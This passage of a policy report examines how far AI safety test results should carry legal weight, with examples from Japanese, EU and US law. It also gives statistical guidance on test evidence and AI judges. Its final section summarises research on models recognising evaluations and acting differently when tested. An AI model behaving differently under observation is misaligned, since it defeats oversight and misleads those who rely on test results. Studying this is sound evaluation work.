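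Courts can give more weight to compliance with a detailed standard when the standard addresses the specific risk that caused the harm. In 2007 a court in Hiroshima prefecture said that, unless there were special circumstances, judges could presume that a child seat meeting the national standard had no defect in its restraining function. J-AISI's tool has no pass mark, so a company has no comparable standard to meet.

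The EU is about to apply product liability to software as well. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. An injured person will have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A developer that tested its software thoroughly will still have to pay if the software was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

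If an injured person presents a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which can include its test records. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. A developer isn't entitled to the opposite presumption, that its product had no defect, merely because it followed those rules. In most cases the developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but not just because its own tests found nothing.

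The directive would do little to help the customer whose prescriptions leaked, since it doesn't cover a loss of privacy alone. It would matter if the chatbot told her to take twice the correct dose and she became ill. Good test results might then help show that the chatbot was generally accurate, but she could still win without proving anyone had been careless.

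## How much legal effect the state should give a result

No Japanese statute gives legal effect to a result from J-AISI's tool, but the Diet could pass one. The Diet could tell authorities to consider good results, make courts assume that a tested company was careful, or stop injured people from suing such a company. The table lists options from weakest to strongest and applies each to the case of the customer whose prescriptions leaked, assuming that the pharmacy chain holds whatever result or certificate the rule requires.

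| Legal effect | Who must prove what | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| No stated effect | She proves that the chain was careless; the chain may offer its results if the rules of evidence allow it | Nothing |
| Admissible evidence | The same, but the court has to let the results in | Nothing, though she may need an expert to answer them |
| Factor that authorities must consider | An authority investigating the chain must look at the results, but can still find against it | Nothing in her own lawsuit |
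| Rebuttable presumption of care | The court assumes that the chain was careful until she produces evidence that it wasn't | Cases in which the evidence is thin, or only the chain has it |
| Safe harbour | The chain proves that it met the conditions, and other signs of carelessness stop mattering | The part of her claim that the rule covers |
| Full immunity | The chain proves that it has the certificate; at most, she can still try to prove deliberate wrongdoing | Almost everything, even if the chain was careless |

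The first two options hardly differ in Japan, where civil courts admit nearly any evidence and let the judge decide how much weight to give it. The task force's English slides recommend that results should be able to "serve as evidence", but in Japan they already can. In the United States, rules on hearsay and expert testimony can keep a test report from reaching a jury, so a statute declaring the report relevant has more effect there.

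A presumption of care can also be weaker than it sounds. In an ordinary negligence claim, the customer already has to prove that the chain was careless, so the presumption helps the chain only if it increases the evidence she needs. It could matter more in a contract claim, where Japanese law can require the company to prove that a failure wasn't its fault. Lawmakers also have to decide what defeats the presumption. A log showing one unfixed leak would defeat it if any credible evidence is enough, but if the law requires stronger proof than usual, she could lose a case that she would win today.

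### Sandboxes and standards in the EU

In an EU regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a new AI system for a limited time, under an authority's supervision and following an agreed plan. The authority sees far more than J-AISI does when a company downloads J-AISI's tool, but the EU gives the outcome only a modest legal effect.

Article 57 of the AI Act, as amended (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*), requires the authority to write an exit report on what the company did and learned. The company can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the outside organisations that carry out conformity assessments) must take these documents "positively into account" to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". The company still has to go through the assessment, and nobody has to presume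 it will pass.

The protection from fines is firmer. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities can't fine it for breaking the AI Act. If another authority, for example a data protection authority, also took an active part and gave guidance, the company is safe from fines under the law which that authority enforces. But the company remains liable for any damage the experiment does to other people, so if the pharmacy chain's chatbot leaked prescriptions during a sandbox test, the customer could still sue. This division seems sensible, because the state gives up its own fines in return for learning about the risk, while people who are harmed can still claim compensation.

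Companies will have to wait to find out what an exit report is worth in practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running and lets the EU's AI Office set up its own. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning, based on sandboxes for financial technology, that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

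Article 40 of the AI Act creates a presumption, which is one step further up the table. It relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a high-risk AI system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority can still show that the system breaks the law. Conforming to a standard on record-keeping would also create no presumption that the system meets the accuracy requirements.

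Following these standards can also spare a company an outside check. Under the July amendments, makers of certain regulated products may assess their own AI only if they have applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, to all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Following the standards does not decide a claim for damages, because the EU's new product liability rules contain no matching presumption.

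The EU defined the legal effect of meeting its standards before anyone had written them, and the standards came late. The amending regulation gives this delay as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected, and the duties for high-risk systems now start in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). J-AISI would face the same problem if the Diet promised a presumption for good results before anyone had decided what counted as a good result.

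### Texas, Colorado and Ohio

Texas's presumption is the most generous but probably the least useful. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* sets no conditions for its "rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care" as the AI law requires, so a company that has never tested anything gets the same presumption as one that tests every week. The presumption may also matter little, because several of the law's main prohibitions, such as the one on discrimination, apply only to companies that act with intent.

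The same law has a defence that does reward testing. A court cannot hold a company liable under the law if the company discovered its violation through testing (including red teaming), through outside feedback or by following a state agency's guidelines. The defence also covers a violation discovered through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the generative AI guidance of the US standards agency NIST or with another recognised framework.

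The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists compliance with the NIST framework as a safe harbour in its own right. The statute reads more narrowly, making compliance a condition for relying on an internal review. A company that fully followed NIST but first learned of its violation from the attorney general would struggle to use this clause. The clause doesn't require the company to fix what its review found, though a separate one gives companies 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them.

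All this protects companies only from actions by the attorney general. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives the attorney general sole power to enforce it and sets penalties of up to 200,000 dollars for a violation that a company can't cure. The law gives injured people no right to sue under it. A Texan with an ordinary negligence claim seems to be no better or worse off.

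Colorado tried something closer to what the Japanese task force had in mind. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. In a case brought by the attorney general, a company that had carried out the Act's specific duties, such as impact assessments, would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The Act also offered a defence to companies that found a violation through testing or review, fixed it, and otherwise followed NIST's AI framework or a similar one. This defence was better drafted than the Texan one because it required the company to fix the violation.

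No company used either provision, because Colorado repealed the Act before its start date of 30 June 2026 (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, which will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The new law relies on notices to consumers and drops the duty of reasonable care (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so there is no longer a duty that a company could be presumed to have met. Goodwin still expects businesses to use AI governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

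Ohio has a safe harbour that applies to private lawsuits, though it concerns cybersecurity rather than AI. Under a 2018 law, a business sued over a data breach has a defence if it had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO 27000 standards. The business must prove that it both wrote and followed the programme. The programme must also suit the business's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. When the framework changes, the business has one year to conform to the new version.

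The defence can defeat a customer's whole tort claim about poor security, though the customer could still sue for breach of contract. A pharmacy chain in Ohio could not qualify for it with a test score, because the defence depends on the chain's whole data-protection programme. Connecticut passed a milder law in 2021. A similar programme there protects a business only from punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, so the victim can still recover the actual loss.

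### California's retreat from immunity

California's proposal started near the bottom of the table and ended near the top. In March 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would give everyone involved a complete defence, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

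The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity" and gave the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software into its vehicles, notices serious safety problems, and sends the vehicles out anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer, and the main sanction would be that the certifier might lose its designation. The committee also noted that companies using certified AI would have a reason not to look for dangers, because harm from a danger they didn't know about could never count as intentional.

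A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies and that independent experts could set strong standards and keep them current while still answering to the government. The trial lawyers' association, Consumer Attorneys of California, replied that courts could already give a company credit for meeting a good standard. This is a strong objection to immunity, because a careful company that meets a good standard will usually do well in court without it, so immunity makes the most difference when the standard is bad.

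McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Companies that only used the product would no longer benefit. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, which is a fairly low bar. The presumption was still in the bill when the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed it that May. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the 2026 versions no longer included it.

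By June 2026 the bill had turned to public standards, providing for a state commission that would write a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced one for systems that went well beyond it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the state's Chamber of Commerce, which asked whether these standards would be advice or "de facto regulatory benchmarks". The Chamber also doubted that seven commissioners could judge AI in every field from medicine to transport.

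Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much slimmer law on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates no commission and no presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A company isn't liable solely because it ignored such a standard, and nobody needs an audit to release a product. "Relevant" favours neither side, so an injured person could presumably rely on an audit that had found a fault. The provision will take time to matter, since a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for independent verifiers. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

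Other American proposals from 2026 would make independent verification mandatory. In the spring, the Illinois legislature passed a bill that requires the largest AI developers to have an annual outside audit. Under a draft federal bill from June, licensed verifiers would check large developers twice a year, and a federal centre could refer problems to the attorney general for enforcement. According to the Assembly committee, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. At least some developers, then, will accept outside audits without asking for immunity in return.

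### Twenty hours of review or 1,200

US medical device law shows how much review an agency may do before its decision has a strong legal effect. Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let Medtronic sell the device because it was substantially equivalent to devices already on the market, but had warned that this decision was not an endorsement of the device's safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed Lohr's claims to go ahead. The Court noted that this kind of review took the FDA about 20 hours on average, compared with about 1,200 for a full premarket approval.

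In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the device had gone through the full procedure. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment, after the doctor inflated it beyond the pressure stated on the label. This time the court blocked the main claims, including negligence in design and testing. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer breaks the FDA's requirements and state law provides a matching claim. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, doubting that Congress had meant to take away injured patients' remedies when it passed a law to make devices safer.

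A federal statute stops states from adding to federal requirements for a device. The court found that full approval imposes such requirements while the equivalence route generally does not, and it based its decision on that difference, not on the hours of review. But device-specific requirements and long reviews go together, because the FDA has to study a device closely to set requirements for it. The manufacturer then can't make changes that affect the device's safety without the agency's permission, so a chatbot whose underlying model changes every few months would fit badly into such a system.

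Deep review also takes a lot of staff time. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the equivalence route and gave full approval to 32. At 1,200 hours each, those 32 would take 38,400 hours, or a year's work for about 20 people, whom J-AISI could hardly spare. J-AISI does not review the results that companies get from its tool, so those results have had far less government review than even Lohr's pacemaker.

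### Why protect companies that test?

The companies on the Japanese task force wanted to know how much testing was enough. At present a judge may decide that years after an accident. If a legal rule set the amount in advance, companies could plan and buy insurance accordingly. This is a good argument for a clear standard, but a weaker one for legal protection. If J-AISI published specific targets for pharmacy chatbots, companies would know what to aim for even if meeting them had no fixed effect in court.

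Supporters also hope that legal protection will lead to more testing. In the earlier example, protection was worth 200,000 yen a year to the pharmacy chain. A presumption would be worth less, because it changes the outcome only in close cases. If it changed the outcome in one case out of four, it would be worth 50,000 yen a year, which would not pay for many test questions.

The best reason to give a result legal effect is to encourage candour, because a company's own test records can be used against it. The sandbox rule and Colorado's repealed defence are both meant to correct this by protecting companies that disclose or repair a fault. The state bears the loss by giving up fines. It is much harder to justify encouraging candour by reducing victims' compensation.

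### Objections, and ways to meet them

The California Senate committee feared that companies would do only enough to get a certificate. Suppose the pharmacy chain could text customers a code before the chatbot discusses their prescriptions. The codes cost 500,000 yen a year and prevent an average of 900,000 yen a year in harm to customers. Under ordinary negligence law, the chain has good reason to pay for them, because a court would probably find it negligent without them. If a certificate gives the chain immunity without requiring codes, the chain can save 500,000 yen a year by leaving them out, while its customers suffer an average of 900,000 yen a year in harm.

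Lawmakers can reduce this problem by limiting the protection to the risks that the test covered. A certificate for resisting abusive language would then give no protection in a case about leaked prescriptions. They can also withdraw the protection for faults that the company knew about. This rule should extend to faults that the company ought to have noticed, for example because customers had complained, since otherwise it would reward ignorance. A company that finds a fault needs a fair chance to repair it, perhaps 30 days, with the dangerous function switched off in the meantime if the risk is serious. With these limits, the chain would still have a reason to buy the codes once it knew that strangers could get past the chatbot.

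Tests also go out of date, and a legal rule can continue to give a test effect long after engineers have stopped trusting it. Ohio's one-year deadline is a simple answer, and an AI rule could add an expiry date for each result. Protection should also end when the company makes a significant change to the model, the data or the system's permissions. The first version of SB 813 included a basic form of both limits, since it required certifiers to state how long a certificate lasted and which updates required a new one. Short periods make the protection more expensive to keep, which would burden small companies most.

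Expiry dates and limits on scope don't help a customer who is harmed while the protection is valid. Under a safe harbour, the customer usually bears that loss. A state can avoid this by protecting companies only from fines or, like Connecticut, from punitive damages, so that customers can still claim compensation. If it wants to protect companies from compensation claims too, it can pay victims from a fund. The United States does this for certain medicines and vaccines used in public health emergencies, whose makers have broad immunity. But a fund needs money and somebody to judge the claims, so for a pharmacy chatbot that leaks data, it would be simpler to let the customer sue.

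The companies that benefit from a test may also have helped to write it. Fathom, the sponsor of California's SB 813, hoped to become a certifier. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. The enacted version lets verifiers charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. It also requires verifiers to report funding changes that affect their independence. A company could still switch to a more lenient verifier the following year. The state could prevent this by assigning verifiers to companies, though companies would probably resist. This objection is the hardest to answer through drafting alone, and it also applies to Japan, where AI suppliers dominated the task force.

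### What the Japanese tool's results could justify

Results from J-AISI's tool can already be used as evidence without a new law. The government could reasonably go further and tell authorities to consider them. METI's guidance on civil liability could mention records from the tool as one possible sign that a company took reasonable measures, if the company discloses its questions, failures and repairs. This would not bind the courts. Officials who investigate an AI incident under Article 16 of the AI law could also ask for the same record before they give advice.

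The sandbox approach of waiving fines would have little effect in Japan, because the AI law has no penalties yet. The planned penalties are for ignoring the state's requests or orders, and a good privacy score is not a defence against that charge. If the Diet later introduces fines for careless testing or deployment, it could waive them for companies that use the tool to find a fault, then report and repair it.

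A presumption of due care would need a pass mark, which the tool doesn't have, and adding one wouldn't be enough. If the Diet set the mark at 94 for privacy, a court would have to presume that the pharmacy took due care with its leaking chatbot, which scored about 95, but not with the repaired version, which scored about 92. The repaired version could probably have passed too if the questions had been easier.

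When the Japanese court presumed that a child seat had no defect in its restraining function, it had a national standard for exactly that function. Something similar may be possible for a few narrow AI risks. J-AISI could develop its healthcare guide into a standard requiring a chatbot with access to prescriptions to refuse anyone who hasn't proved their identity. An accredited tester would try to make the chatbot break that rule, using questions the company had never seen, and the result would lapse after a year or after any important change. A chain that passed might deserve a presumption that it had taken reasonable care against this one kind of leak, which the customer could still rebut. This test would differ from the present tool, even if it borrowed some of the code.

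A safe harbour or immunity would require still more, and J-AISI has no power to grant either. The Diet would have to do it, and nothing in the present tool could justify taking compensation away from injured people based on a test that the company designed, ran and marked with an AI judge it had set up itself.

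## Turning a test run into evidence

A score is weak evidence if the pharmacy chain can't explain how it was produced. The companies on J-AISI's task force wrote in its full report that a company needs to record the model version, prompts, data, settings and logs behind each result, and its reasons for accepting or rejecting the result. They also found that storing and reviewing these records was expensive, and that too much record-keeping got in the way of the work. They wanted to distinguish the minimum evidence from the desirable evidence, but did not define either.

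### A procedure in ten steps

No Japanese authority requires the following steps. They are based on advice from the task force and recent research, arranged here in an order the pharmacy chain could follow.

1. Define the system and its use. The chain records which model, instructions, filters, permissions and databases make up the chatbot, who will use it, and for what.
2. List the foreseeable harms and rate how serious and how likely each one is.
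3. Choose tests for the serious harms, and write down why each test should reveal the problem.
4. Fix the thresholds before the main run. One might be that no answer may reveal a stranger's prescription, and another that at least 95% of the other answers must be acceptable.
5. Run each question several times, because the same question can produce different answers.
6. Have people mark a sample of the answers without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, then compare the two.
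7. Record the decision, including who approved the launch, on what grounds, and which known faults remained.
8. Correct the faults, the most serious first, and note exactly what changed.
9. Retest with the old questions and some new ones. The new ones show whether the repair works beyond the examples the engineers had in front of them.
10. Set triggers for testing again, such as a new model version, changed permissions, a new group of users or a complaint. Add a date for the next test even if nothing changes.

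How a company rates harm affects what it tests. AIQMI's *WG2 2025 年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), a casebook from a Japanese AI quality group, describes a company that rates severity on five levels, with separate scales for injury, financial loss and human rights. A leaked prescription might score zero for injury but reach the top level for human rights. If the chain rated only injuries, it would probably write very few privacy questions.

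Fixing thresholds in advance is hard. The casebook warns of "criteria drift", in which experts change their standards as they mark answers. A pharmacist might realise only after reading fifty answers that the chatbot shouldn't even confirm that somebody is a customer. To deal with this, the chain can mark a small trial batch, settle the thresholds, and then use different questions for the main run. If it changes a threshold later, it should record the date and the reason, because otherwise a lawyer will suspect it made the change to fit the result.

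Producing this evidence also requires the AI supplier's cooperation. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that almost signed an AI platform licence banning any "test or review" of the platform. The parties removed the clause after last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies must ensure that their contracts let them test AI used in high-stakes settings, and a private buyer can ask for the same right.

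The supplier must also tell the chain when the model changes. In the slide presentation *AI-IRS*, J-AISI's chief researcher Nimura (2026) proposes that companies share lists of their systems' components in a common format. Nimura also argues that replaying old tests isn't enough after launch, because real users, data and tools shape what an AI system does, and recommends recreating incidents from what actually happened. So if a customer reports a leak, the chain should turn that conversation into a new test.

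### What to keep

The table suggests where the chain could draw the line that the task force asked for.

| Part of the record | Minimum | Desirable |
|---|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model, instructions, filters and permissions on the test date | A saved copy that the chain can run again |
| Harms | The list, with ratings and reasons | Comments from pharmacists, customers and others outside the project |
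| Tests | All questions, the expected responses, why the chain chose them, and dated thresholds | Evidence that the questions resemble real conversations |
| Results | Every answer and verdict, including failed runs, and the judge's version and instructions | The documents the chatbot retrieved, the tools it used, and the margin of error |
| Check on the judge | How many answers people marked, and where they disagreed with the judge | Separate error rates for each version of the chatbot |
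| Decision | Who decided, when and why, with any known faults | The views of staff who disagreed |
| Follow-up | Repairs, retests and triggers | A log of suppliers' updates, and tests based on real incidents |

The minimum record is mostly text that the software already produces, plus a few pages that somebody has to write. The reasons are most worth recording at the time, because staff may leave or forget them before a case reaches court.

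According to AIQMI, a full trace of an AI system's work, including every document it retrieved, helps engineers find the cause of a fault but can also expose health information that customers never meant the developers to see. The pharmacy chain can avoid most of this problem by testing with invented patients. For live conversations, it would have to filter out sensitive details before storing the log.

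### What a clean result can prove

If a chatbot fails none of its questions, its true failure rate may still be well above zero. Suppose it fails in a proportion p of all the situations that the test represents. The chance that n independent questions all produce good answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Questions, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
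|---|---|
| 26 | 10.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 258 | 1.2% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

J-AISI's supplied set has about 26 automated questions for each perspective, so a system with a perfect result for privacy could still have a failure rate of roughly one in nine. A perfect result on all 258 questions lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 1.2%, but only for the average across all ten perspectives, and the rate for privacy alone could be higher. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high for a busy service, as it would mean about 100 failures in 100,000 conversations.

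This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If the chain writes 26 questions and rewords each of them ten times, it has 260 questions but much less than 260 questions' worth of information, because a chatbot that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. Statisticians estimate the effective number as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of versions of each question and r, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their results go together. With r at 0.5, the 260 questions are worth about 47, and the upper bound rises from about 1% to about 6%.

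When some answers do fail, the chain can estimate its margin of error by resampling whole groups of related questions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, uses this method. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples from 82 papers, keeping all the comparisons from each paper together to avoid counting related comparisons as independent evidence.

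Running the same question many times reveals faults that appear only occasionally, though it doesn't make up for a shortage of questions. If a question produces a leak 5% of the time, a single run has a 5% chance of catching it, 20 runs have a 64% chance, and 59 runs have a 95% chance.

The test questions must also resemble real use. Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month, 100 of them with persistent strangers who want someone else's prescriptions. If it fails in 0.1% of the ordinary conversations and 20% of those with the strangers, that makes about 10 ordinary failures and 20 with the strangers, or about 0.3% overall. A test with only ordinary questions would put the failure rate at about 0.1% and miss the most harmful failures. The bound is no use against someone who keeps trying different approaches until one works, because that person isn't picking questions at random.

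### Checking the AI judge against people

All of this assumes that the verdicts are right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers (2%) are bad, and the AI judge catches 80% of the bad answers but also flags 5% of the good ones. It will flag 16 bad answers and 49 good ones, for a reported failure rate of 6.5%. About three quarters of the flagged answers are good, and four bad answers are missed.

If the chain knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the total:

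true failure rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test.

The chain has to estimate both error rates from answers that people have marked, and when failures are rare, small mistakes in these estimates change the corrected failure rate a lot. The corrected rate would be 3.3% if the false-alarm rate were really 4%, but only 0.7% if it were 6%. To estimate a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, people would have to mark about 1,800 good answers.

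Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out how many marked answers a company needs for a less demanding purpose in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their example judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and passed 30% of all answers. Even with unlimited test answers, they needed about 200 human-marked answers to get a 95% interval less than ten percentage points wide. An interval of that width might be good enough to compare general quality, but it is far too wide for prescription leaks.

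For rare and serious faults, the chain would do better to have people read all 65 flagged answers. This removes the false alarms and identifies the 16 real faults, which the engineers need to see anyway. If people also read 200 of the 935 answers that the judge passed, they have only a 62% chance of seeing even one of the four faults it missed. Where possible, the chain should add a simple check that doesn't depend on an AI judge, such as searching every answer for the names of the invented patients' medicines.

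### How good are the judges?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that judges can err in either direction. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio models safer, compares an AI judge with people on 500 answers. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones as unsafe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. A good pharmacy chatbot often answers this way, so such a judge could make it look much worse than it is.

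Missing a violation is more dangerous than wrongly flagging an acceptable answer. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle human rights, found that three AI judges (Grok, Gemini and Fanar) made the first error more often than the second. Without examples to guide it, Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every acceptable answer it wrongly flagged.

A judge can also change its verdict for reasons unrelated to safety. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of harmful answers a judge missed could rise by up to 24 percentage points when the style of the answers changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges which had agreed well with people in earlier checks often did little better than chance in deliberate attacks on chatbots, where the answers often look unusual.

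There is less evidence about Japanese. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared two AI judges with people across five countries, including Japan, and found that they agreed on about 80% to 89% of answers. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which used Japanese school tests, found almost no relationship between AI and human marks for the Japanese-language subject. This gives the pharmacy chain a reason to check its own judge, but the subject had only four open-ended questions, too few to prove that AI judges can't mark Japanese.

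Percentages of agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. If 98% of answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 98% of the time but catches none of the bad answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore recommends measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance, on which this judge would score zero.

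Combining several judges, as the task force suggested, helps if they make different mistakes, but they may all miss the same problems. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judges marked about 280,000 answers, and all three agreed on only about 22% of them. Two of the three were small models, and the larger judges in *XL-SafetyBench* agreed much more often. A majority vote among weak judges will still produce a verdict every time, so the chain should record how often the judges disagreed, and people should read the answers they disagreed on.

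Better instructions may help more than extra judges. AIQMI gives an example by Asei Sugiyama of Citadel AI, one of the companies on the task force. A user asks a financial chatbot for help with a comic about a man who tries to cheat the limits on tax-free investment accounts. The chatbot suggests several tricks, including opening accounts in relatives' names. A judge given general instructions to check relevance gave the answer full marks. When its instructions included the investment rules and barred the chatbot from suggesting forbidden methods even in fiction, the judge scored the same answer zero.

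### Did the repair work?

When two versions of a system answer the same questions, only the answers whose verdict changed help to show which version is better. Suppose three answers change from fail to pass, and none changes the other way. If the repair had made no difference, each change would have been equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of all three going the same way would be

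p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

A result this lopsided would therefore occur by chance one time in four. With six changes in one direction and none in the other, p falls to 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

In the earlier example, the pharmacy chain's privacy score fell from 95 to 92 after the engineers fixed a leak. One answer improved and three got worse, which gives p = 0.63, so the fall is no evidence that the new version is worse in general. Testing the whole system is also a clumsy way to check one repair. The engineers could instead take the question that caused the leak and ask it 50 times in each version. If the old version leaked 12 times and the new one never did, p would be about 0.0002. That would be good evidence that they had fixed this leak, but they would need other questions to see whether they had fixed similar ones.

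If the model has changed, the AI judge may be more lenient with one version than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, because the judge was much less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's and no single correction could suit both.

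Lee and colleagues showed that their correction still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler's example shows how badly the correction can fail when those rates change. Using separate human-marked answers for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but the lead of about 15 points was still too large. After a supplier replaces its model, the pharmacy chain should therefore have people mark some of the new model's answers before it trusts the comparison. If the judge is poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the best result.

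### Does the test measure what it claims to?

A test with many questions and a perfect judge can still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were open to dispute, as is common with ideas like harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from data that was easy to get, and another 27% took some. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

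The pharmacy chain shouldn't assume, then, that a well-known benchmark can support its case. It can make its claim narrower and easier to test. "The chatbot protects privacy" could mean many things. If the claim is instead that "the chatbot does not reveal prescriptions to people who haven't proved their identity", engineers know what to ask the chatbot and a judge knows what the result covers. Ho and colleagues argue that one-off benchmarks also miss how people use a system and how it changes over time. They point out that US agencies must test high-impact AI in realistic conditions before using it and monitor it afterward.

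*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) is a controlled experiment that measured how much a model's score rises when test data leaks into its training. Singh created 2,048 sets of programming tasks in which the right choice depended on an arbitrary private fact that no model could work out. For each set, one version of a model was trained on the fact and another was not. Training on the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was almost as large when Singh reworded the tasks, so paraphrasing a public question isn't enough to remove the advantage of having trained on it.

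The problem also affects published models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes tests of four models on 20 benchmarks, in which the researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same benchmarks with their answers, and once copied a spelling mistake. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, its average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first place to last. This method is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those items anyway, but two of the other models lost less than 1.5 points under the same method. If the chatbot's score on J-AISI's public questions jumps after an update, the chain should check whether it does equally well on unpublished questions.

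### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Because the researchers asked directly, these scores are an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted.

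A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could distinguish test prompts from real ones from the internal activity of each of the six models they studied.

Evidence conflicts on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites studies in which models that recognised a test tended to act more safely, but also one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most a small effect. The kind of test may matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied Qwen3-32B, a model whose written reasoning sometimes mentioned being tested. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described the test as one of ability rather than safety.

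An artificial test can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), one model refused outright 5.8 percentage points less often when researchers presented the same task as hypothetical instead of real. Across 35 models, saying that the situation was real or that a grader would assess the answer reduced compliance by about 5 percentage points on average.

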